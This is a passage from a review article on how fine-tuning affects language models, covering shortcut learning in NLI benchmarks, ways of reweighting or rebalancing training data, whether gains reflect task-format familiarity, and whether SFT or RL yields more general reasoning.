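Here θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The training procedure gradually shifts weight back to the ordinary loss. With the penalty, the model scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MultiNLI. The penalty restored about two thirds of the HANS performance lost in fine-tuning, and about a third on the tests for the other two tasks, while lowering in-domain scores by at most 1.6 points.

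With much more data, the shortcut can weaken again. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned models on all of MultiNLI and tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the data. The table gives the median of six runs, and the last column averages the two scores before it.

| Model | Passes | Overlap is right | Overlap is misleading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50.5% |
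| BERT-Base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-Large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT-Large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.0% |

Five extra passes raised accuracy on MultiNLI itself by no more than 1.5 points, so a team watching only the in-domain score would have had little reason to keep training.

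Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap as the difference between the two HANS scores. By that measure, longer training reduced BERT-Base's reliance from 93.7 points to 18.5, but its average accuracy barely rose above chance. It seems to have stopped giving "entailment" as its answer to almost every question without learning when that answer is correct. The other three models did learn to tell the two kinds of question apart.

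Rare counterexamples may explain the difference between the two studies. McCoy and colleagues found that only 261 of MultiNLI's roughly 390,000 training examples contradict the overlap rule. A random sample of 1,536, the largest that Utama and colleagues used, would contain about one of these. Each pass through the full training set includes all 261. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at learning from such rare cases, and that this ability comes from pretraining. In support, they found that larger pretrained models were much better than smaller ones at predicting words in unusual sentences, but only slightly better in ordinary ones.

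Overlap remained a problem in other tasks. In paraphrase detection, the best model, ELECTRA-Large, got only 42.0% of the misleading pairs right after six passes through the training data. In judging whether a passage answers a question, a larger model did better, but extra passes made almost no difference.

All of these models are old and small, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and Bandel and colleagues warn against extending their findings to other shortcuts. Larger models can still depend on wording, though. GPT-4.1 did much worse on Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles when the direction words changed.

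### Removing cues from the training data

When a cue predicts the answer in a dataset, the obvious remedy is to discard examples until it no longer does. Zhang and colleagues did this for the number of rules in SimpleLogic problems, keeping equal numbers of true and false answers at each rule count up to 80. BERT's accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, although it still trained only on rules-first problems. The model trained on the original data scored 7 points lower on six-step problems from the rebalanced data than on ordinary rules-first ones, which confirms that it had been using the cue.

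To end up with as many examples as before, the researchers had to generate ten times as many. The cost rises steeply for stronger cues. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", then only 1 − p of them are false, but half of the balanced set must be. The number of problems to generate, as a multiple of the number kept, is therefore at least

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so k is about 5.5. Among those whose average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, 97.5% are true and k is 20. Restricting these further to problems with a specific number of rules raises the share to 99.1% and k to about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is infeasible to remove all such cues at once.

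This is a convincing objection to generating problems at random and throwing most of them away. A program could throw away far fewer by building true and false problems in matched pairs, with the same number of facts and rules in each problem, but it would still balance only the features its designers had thought of.

### Giving some examples less weight

Another approach keeps every example but gives some less weight. In a method called product of experts, developers first train a model that can use only the cue, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. While training the main model, they multiply its probabilities by those of the cue-only model. The main model then learns little from examples the cue-only model already gets right, and more from the rest.

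Mathew tried a simplified version on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters. It sets each example's weight to

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where c is the limited model's highest probability for any label and ε is a constant. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The share of questions on which the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

Whether that fall is large depends on how often the hypothesis-only model is right, because a perfect model would agree with it exactly that often. Mathew gives two conflicting figures for this, 45.8% and 57.7%. If 45.8% is correct, the new training removed essentially all of the excess agreement. The 57.7% figure can't describe the same hypothesis-only model, because a model that is right 89.1% of the time would then have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of the questions, where both are right, and the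 measured agreement is lower than that.

The formula is also flawed because it lowers the weight of every example on which the limited model is confident, even if that model is wrong. A hypothesis that contains "nobody" but is an entailment would count for less, although such examples could teach a model not to rely on the word. On 150 test questions with negation and high word overlap, the new training raised accuracy from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six questions, which is weak evidence that the method works.

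Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for shortcuts in the training process itself, so nobody has to name the cue. Their method uses gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters would most quickly change the loss on that example. The method, called SART, combines two signs that an example encourages a shortcut:

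- Its gradient points in a different direction from the average gradient on a small validation set that follows the intended rule.
- Most of its gradient comes from the final answer, not from the reasoning steps before it.

SART gives less weight to examples with these signs. It also removes the part of their gradients that lies along the validation gradient and halves the part that comes from the final answer.

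The researchers tested SART on three artificial tasks. In one, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. In each task, 70% of the 2,000 training examples follow the shortcut and 30% follow the true rule. The table shows average accuracy across the three tasks on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

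| Training method | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.4% |
| Discard examples the model is already confident about | 54.6% |
| Discard examples estimated to do harm | 47.7% |
| SART, lower weights only | 40.1% |
| SART, edited gradients only | 40.5% |
| SART, both | 87.9% |

These are large gains, but the conditions were favourable. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and SART used 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule. None of the 11 methods compared added those 500 examples to the training data, which would have tested whether the gradient calculations were necessary. A team fine-tuning a model on a real benchmark would first have to find examples free of the shortcut, which is often the hardest step.

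It is also unclear why the gradient editing works. If an example's gradient points against the validation gradient, removing the opposing component prevents harm. But the method also edits examples whose gradients point weakly in the same direction as the validation gradient, and there it removes the helpful component.

### When the bias survives

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to balance thousands of words at once (3,866 in SNLI) by weighting the training examples so that each common word would occur equally often with each label. This reduced the average difference between a word's label shares and an even split from 5.7 percentage points to 4.0 in SNLI, and from 15.4 to 4.7 in QQP. In MultiNLI, the weights made the imbalance worse.

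The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on the weighted data. To test it for bias, they took the 50 words most strongly tied to each label, leaving out very common ones, and found the test examples that contained them. They compared the model's accuracy on examples that had the word's usual label with its accuracy on examples that had a different label. A model that doesn't rely on these words should do equally well on both.

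Models trained on the weighted SNLI and QQP data still did better on the usual labels. The difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.000012), though the p-values were higher than for models trained on the original data. On QNLI, a question-answering dataset with fewer lexical cues, models showed little evidence of bias even before the weighting. Small networks trained from scratch on the weighted data were also biased, so pretraining can't be the only source of the bias.

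These tests show that some difference remained, but a p-value does not measure its size. Part of the difference may also come from the quality of the examples. Serrano and colleagues suggest that some examples with unusual labels are of lower quality, in which case even a model that ignored the telltale words would do worse on them.

Balancing single words made word pairs less balanced. In a random sample of pairs from SNLI, the average imbalance rose from 5.9 points to 12.2. It also rose for QNLI and, slightly, for QQP. A model could therefore use combinations of words to recover much of the information that single words had carried about the right answer.

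Weighting the training examples also cannot make them more varied. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 examples with other labels. To balance the labels for that word alone, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of each contradiction. A large model could easily memorise 13 examples and learn nothing general about the word.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias. Their evidence supports this for reweighting. Writing new examples can work better, as it did in Kavumba and colleagues' experiment with COPA, but that took 500 new sentences, and doing the same for SNLI would take about 550,000.

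## Does fine-tuning only teach the format, or bring out an ability already there?

Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from practice with a test's format, which lets a model show an ability it already had. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 pretrained models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two popular benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

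By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, for example by mixing question-and-answer examples into the pretraining data. Unlike training on the test questions themselves, they consider this acceptable or at least unavoidable. Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the researchers compared models trained before and after November 2023, using the equation

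A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point where accuracy starts to rise above the chance level r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The main quantity of interest, θ, is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and compared them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples.

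| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining leads is statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had some.

The researchers also created such a lead on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice data, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they trained both the copies and the originals on the same data, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

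For GSM8K, this doesn't prove that the newer models' advantage was only a matter of format, because 600,000 mathematics examples can teach methods as well as format. The evidence for MMLU is stronger because the researchers also changed the format of the test.

### Multiple choice as a skill of its own

MMLU normally has the model pick from four listed options. In a "cloze" test, the model isn't shown the options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. With this method, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell from about 7 points to 0.8, without any fine-tuning. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not seem to have much more knowledge.

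Changing the format in the other direction gave newer models a lead. On HellaSwag and the science benchmark ARC, which normally use the cloze method, newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 11.4 points on HellaSwag and 12.0 on ARC. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice questions nearly removed both leads, although those questions came from other benchmarks. Memorised test questions would not easily explain this pattern, since only the format had changed.

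Many earlier comparisons between models now look doubtful. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had similar accuracy for the same amount of pretraining. The researchers also measured how much the accuracy achieved with a given amount of computation had improved since November 2023. After the extra training, that improvement was only about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K.

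Practice also lowered the model size at which an ability seemed to appear. Older models first scored above chance on MMLU at around the size of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at around the size of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The smaller models therefore had some knowledge even when they scored at chance, and could use it once they had learned the format.

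### Preparing the base model too

The same problem arises when researchers compare a fine-tuned model with its own base model, since only one of them has practised. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave both models practice in two stages:

1. The model trains with RL on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the basic format.
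2. It then trains with RL on the test questions without their answers. It answers each question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one.

Before this treatment, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27.1 points higher than their base model on mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. Results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model show what causes such a change.

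| Model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | OlympiadBench, before | OlympiadBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned with RL | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Lead | 49.4 points | 5.8 points | 14.6 points | 2.9 points |

The base model's score of 0.6% was a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The model had only one correct answer to learn from, and the second stage could reward only answers it already produced. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and found that they did almost as well on the other half, so the gains did not require training on the exact test questions.

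They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That may go too far, because hundreds of steps of RL on mathematics problems could improve a model's reasoning as well as its format, just as the original fine-tuning could. The fine-tuned Llama model also still solved about 30% more OlympiadBench problems than its base model, and the "before" scores came from other papers, whose test conditions may have differed. But the experiment does show that a few hundred steps of RL could reproduce most of the advantage.

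One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. These models were trained with SFT on solutions from a much stronger model, so they may have learned something the base model could not find by practising on its own.

Practice without known answers can also go badly wrong. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for one small model on a test of clinical diagnosis, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, since always giving the same answer is an easy way to agree with the majority.

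### How much depends on the prompt?

A fine-tuned model's score, like a base model's, can hide an ability. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow users' requests. They tested the models on GSM8K both with no solved examples in the prompt and with eight.

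| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The tuned Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base model with no examples in the prompt, but the gap shrank to 3.9 points with eight examples. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on their own reasoning.

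However, the comparison without examples was unfair to the tuned models. Each model had 20 attempts at each question and got credit if any of them was right. The base models' attempts varied because they began with different words, while the tuned models used a setting that makes 20 attempts nearly identical. Variety can raise the score a lot, since a model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would get credit for 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the questions. The tuned models also had to write their answers in JSON, a structured data format, while a second language model picked out the base models' answers from ordinary text.

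The tuned Llama3-70B's own improvement, from 58.2% to 91.5%, is more informative. Eight examples are unlikely to have taught it school mathematics, so it must already have been able to solve most of these problems. The lower score is probably due to the way it had to answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues) found that recent strong models such as Qwen2.5 reasoned no better with worked examples in the prompt than when simply asked to reason step by step. This also suggests that the 33-point rise is not a gain in reasoning.

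Munjal and colleagues also tested four tuned models on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters problems so that familiar solution methods no longer work. Llama3-70B fell from 59.8% on the standard Math-500 problems to 22.2%, and Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3%. But the paper gives no scores for the base models on the altered problems, so the drops don't show that instruction tuning caused the weakness. The size of the drop also depended on the program that marked the answers. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points with one program and 16 with another.

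On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base models usually beat the tuned ones, even with one example in the prompt. The unequal sampling affects this result too. The data may also contain an error, since two base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, have identical scores without examples in six of the seven categories.

### Familiar data, transferred skills or a memorised template?

In an earlier study, *ALERT*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate several possible effects of fine-tuning. They started with the 1.3- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OPT, a pretrained model from Meta, and fine-tuned one copy of each on answers alone and another on answers with written explanations. They trained the models on ten datasets and tested them on 20, which they grouped under ten reasoning skills.

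To check whether the models had memorised data, the researchers measured how many words each test dataset shared with the training data. More overlap did not consistently bring larger gains. This makes simple memorisation less likely, but word overlap is a crude measure. It could miss semantic duplicates, such as those Spiesberger and colleagues later found in Olmo 3's training data.

To check whether skills had transferred, they compared gains across the ten categories. Fine-tuning helped with textual entailment, abduction and analogies, but less with common sense or spatial reasoning. The training data covered common sense but not analogies, so the gains did not simply follow the skills the models had practised. The categories also overlap, since several inference datasets count towards both causal reasoning and entailment.

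The clearest results concern format. The model fine-tuned on answers alone did worse than the original OPT when only an exact match with the expected answer counted as correct, but better when the scoring ignored capital letters, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Fine-tuning had improved the model's answers, but exact matching hid the improvement because their formatting had become less reliable.

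This model was also worse at adapting to different prompt templates. Training with explanations reduced the problem, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained that way improved on OPT by 12.6% even under exact matching. But both kinds of fine-tuning left the models more sensitive to the template than OPT was. Learning a format can therefore improve performance on tests that use it and reduce performance on others.

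### When practice does not help

If an unfamiliar format is a model's only obstacle, practice should remove that obstacle. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which practice did not. The model receives a grammar (a set of rules for building strings of symbols) and has to decide whether the rules can produce a particular string. For example, if the rules replace S with A B, A with "x" and B with "y", then S can produce "x y" but not "y x". The test uses 200 randomly generated grammars with up to several hundred rules each, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

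Gemma 3 scored 48.8% with 1 billion parameters and 48.7% with 4 billion, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers fine-tuned both models on questions from 100 of the grammars, with the correct "yes" or "no" for each. They repeated the training five times for each model and found no statistically significant improvement.

Petty and colleagues conclude that failing to understand the task was not the main reason for the low scores. This is convincing, because thousands of solved examples should make clear what the question is and what an answer looks like. The result also shows that models do not always learn a usable shortcut from fine-tuning. One might have been available here, because the strings the grammar could produce were generated from its rules, while the others were random sequences with a different distribution of lengths.

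The experiment is weaker evidence that these models could not learn the task at all, because solving it in general takes many steps and a one-word answer does not let the model write them out. The researchers suggest that training on full derivations might work better.

Larger models had a different problem. The GPT-4.1 models could describe a correct method and often carry it out on short strings, but they guessed more often as the strings got longer. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4%. These models, too, had trouble carrying out the method rather than recognising the task.

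### Facts in the prompt and facts from fine-tuning

A model may also have an ability that it can't apply to what it learns in fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had to answer without seeing the facts again. The facts were fictional or used invented words, so the model could not already know them.

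The researchers used four main sets of facts:

- **Celebrities.** The 3,600 examples describe fictional people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always comes before the description in training. The test gives the description and asks for the name, with four names to choose from.
- **Comparisons.** There are 100 facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples. The model must then choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
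- **Syllogisms.** Each of the 69 examples gives two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model must pick the conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six possible statements.
- **A hierarchy of categories.** The 2,200 short documents describe 110 kinds of animal and object, with invented words in place of real ones. The tests include reversals and conclusions that combine several facts.

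The contrast was greatest for the celebrities. With the facts in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, whereas a model that had only failed to learn the connection would have scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had taught it to favor names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question, and the correct names had never appeared in that position.

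The prompt also worked better than fine-tuning on the comparisons and much better on the syllogisms, where the fine-tuned model did beat chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word associations may be enough for some syllogisms. After reading that all X include Y and all Y include Z, a model may assign a high probability to "all X include Z" without following the logic.

On the hierarchy, putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the right answer. Both methods did poorly when the training documents gave only one fact about a category. A smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse on syllogisms from this set with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, so the advantage depends partly on how well a model uses long prompts.

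As a remedy, the researchers use the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They ask a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, then give it the whole training set along with one document and ask what follows from the two together. They add the results to the original data and fine-tune on everything. This brought accuracy on the celebrity questions close to what the model achieved with the facts in its prompt, and on several other tests it did better than putting the facts in the prompt.

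The method is useful for teaching a model new facts, but the higher scores don't mean that fine-tuning taught it to reverse facts. The added data can contain the reversed statements, so the model may just recall them. Most of the reasoning happened while the researchers prepared the data. These experiments used only Gemini models, though other researchers had found the same failure to reverse facts in other models.

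### New mechanisms or existing ones?

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, offers evidence about whether fine-tuning builds something new inside a model, which test scores can't show directly. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) reports in its review of related work that earlier studies found fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits (small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour) rather than creating new ones.

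Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea on nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and a "thinking" version that had learned to write long chains of thought. The researchers tried to turn the base model into its thinking version without changing its parameters:

1. They grouped the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning by the internal activity that accompanied them. This gave 5 to 15 categories for each model, for behaviours such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
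2. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its internal activity.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activity determined which vector to add.

They then measured how much of the accuracy gap this hybrid closed. For example, if the base model scored 40% and the thinking model 80%, a hybrid that scored 70% would close three quarters of the gap.

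On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap for the four thinking models trained with RL, while adding vectors at only about 5 to 12% of tokens. They closed only 11% for the four trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly taught the models when to use mechanisms they already had, while SFT gave them new ones.

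The result for RL is good evidence that the base models already had much of what they needed, since so few vectors could hardly contain the solutions to the problems. But the hybrid depends on the thinking model at every step to determine when to intervene, and getting that timing right may be a large part of reasoning well.

The conclusion about SFT is less certain because it relies on the method's failure. The models may have learned new mechanisms, or they may have learned to use old ones in ways that a few vectors cannot reproduce. The hybrids also did better with larger SFT models. They closed 15 to 20% of the gap at 14 and 32 billion parameters, but almost none of it for the two smallest models. Still, the SFT models in this study came from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which also kept its lead in Wang and Heckel's experiment after the base model had practised. Two very different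 methods therefore suggest that these models learned more than a format.

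## Do reinforcement learning and worked solutions teach more general reasoning?

SFT can add a mechanism that works on only a few tasks, and RL may help with many tasks by bringing into use a mechanism the model already had. Researchers have to change the task after training to find out which method produces more general reasoning, and the studies that did so disagree.

### A card game with a changed rule

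Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. In their card game, the model gets four cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the out-of-domain test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated this new rule. Every hand in that test contained at least one face card.

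Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. If the king is worth 10, one right answer is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24. If it is worth 13, that formula breaks the rules, but (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24 works. A model that applies the rule it is given can solve both versions, while one that has learned "a king is 10" will keep giving the first formula.

The second task was to follow written directions through real streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and "southwest", then had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

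All the experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. After a first round of SFT, the researchers continued from the same point with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
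| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL also did better when only the images changed. For models trained on black cards, accuracy on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. Another test used only 18 routes from nine cities. After training on routes in New York, the RL model completed 14 of them (77.8%), compared with 3 (16.7%) before this training and 2 (11.1%) after more SFT.

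The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may exaggerate how much of its ability to navigate the model lost. The navigation figures in the table count single steps, and an attempt at a route ends after two failed tries at one step. A model that kept answering with compass directions could therefore fail at the first turn and never reach the steps where it only had to walk forward.

The two methods also gave the model different information. In SFT, the model imitated an ideal answer that listed the cards and their values and went straight to the formula. In RL, it had up to five tries at each hand, and a program told it when a try had failed. RL improved the score under the changed rule by 0.48 points with only one try per hand and by 5.99 points with ten. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included failed attempts and the program's messages, and performance under the changed rule still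 got worse. However, the output format still had no room for working out the formula.

The most successful method was a moderate amount of SFT followed by RL. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the base model's rambling answers could not earn useful rewards. RL also failed to correct a navigation model that had overfit to the training rule after too much SFT.

### Training on mathematics alone

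The Qwen3-14B experiment by Huan and colleagues is closer to how developers train reasoning models. The training data contained only mathematics, but the tests also covered other subjects. The Transferability Index reduces the results to a ratio that one benchmark can distort, so the individual scores are more useful. The table compares the RL model with the SFT model that learned from Qwen3-32B's solutions in "thinking" mode.

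| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
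| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL improved every score in the table. SFT came close to RL in mathematics and science and slightly beat it in planning, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at the last three tasks, which need little reasoning. The paper reports that the RL model averages 60.0 on the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, but the model's individual scores on them average 51.0. The SFT model averages 45.3, so RL leads by less than six points, and most of that lead comes from programming.

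Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moved the model from its starting point. They measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as they differ. For the SFT model trained on solutions without "thinking", it was 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on IFEval's instructions. For the RL model, it was 0.084 and 0.019. In one example, a user asks for an email telling their boss they are quitting. An SFT model's response contained 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the RL model's contained 14. The SFT model was apparently using habits from its mathematics training that did not help with the email.

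RL also had more solutions to learn from. By a rough calculation from the training settings, both methods went through the 47,000 problems about one and a half times. SFT therefore used about 70,000 solutions, counting repeats, while the RL model wrote 16 attempts each time it saw a problem, or more than a million in all.

The same study compared 15 other models, all but one released by other developers. All nine SFT models had become worse at the non-reasoning tasks, but eight had improved on reasoning outside mathematics. Five of the six RL models had improved on both. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose than the RL models, which all started from plain pretrained versions.

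In the version of their paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Huan and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on training a model on its own outputs (on-policy training), whether through RL or supervised learning. They had previously credited RL itself. The new conclusion fits the measurements of drift. A model already gives its own sentences a fairly high probability, so it needs only small adjustments to make the good ones more likely. Learning from a different model's solutions can require larger changes, including many unrelated to solving the problem.

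### Fixed instructions and missing steps

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler reason for the failure on the card game. Every training prompt said that face cards were worth 10, so reading that sentence never helped lower the model's loss. The model could learn to answer without using the rule, in which case changing the rule would not change its answers.

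They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of new puzzles. When the prompt asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead, it solved none. The researchers then kept the new prompt but had the scoring program accept only the old words, and the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept answering with the commands it had trained on.

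The researchers varied the instructions during training to break this habit. In Sokoban, each example used four random words for the directions. In the card game, the face cards took different values, such as 8 or 9. They also tried worked solutions in place of bare answers. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
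|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only, fixed instructions | 98% | 0% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, answers only, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, worked solutions, fixed instructions | 100% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, worked solutions, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| A little SFT, then RL | 90% | 69% | 80% | 80% |

Varied instructions clearly solved the problem with Sokoban's commands. On Chu and colleagues' own test, shown in the last column, they raised the score only from 6% to 7%, which contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that varied instructions also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. The likely obstacle was arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training hands did not contain. Models trained on answers alone also scored 4% or less when a hand included a number from 14 to 19, whatever the instructions. With worked solutions, Qwen scored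 at least 80% on those hands.

Worked solutions helped with harder puzzles too. On a larger Sokoban grid with two boxes, Qwen solved 19% after training on answers with fixed instructions and 40% after training on worked solutions with varied instructions. Qwen trained with RL solved 10%.

These results refute the idea that SFT can only memorise, but they don't show that it can replace RL. The worked solutions came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained with RL on the same games. Their RL baseline was also weak in some cases. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on worked solutions. For every method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, including the out-of-domain ones, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

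### A dip before the gain

Huan and colleagues trained their SFT models on worked solutions, but this still harmed some abilities. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that the training had been too short. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with the right final answer.

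After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. But when they continued for eight passes, scores on several benchmarks outside mathematics, including programming, science and instruction following, first fell, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

Response length followed the opposite course, rising sharply early in training and then declining. The longest responses tended to coincide with the worst scores. At that stage, the models often kept exploring approaches that didn't work. Later, their correct answers were shorter and included more self-checking. This suggests that a model learns to imitate long reasoning before it learns to use it well, so a test partway through training can underestimate the final result.

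Ren and colleagues also tested whether the later gains came from repeating the examples or just from more parameter updates. With 640 updates in each case, a model that saw 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on GPQA, while one that saw 20,000 examples once scored 46.8%. A model that saw all 20,000 eight times, in larger batches, scored 63.3%. Repetition eventually did harm, but mainly when the researchers trained for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

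They then kept the longer schedule and changed the data:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
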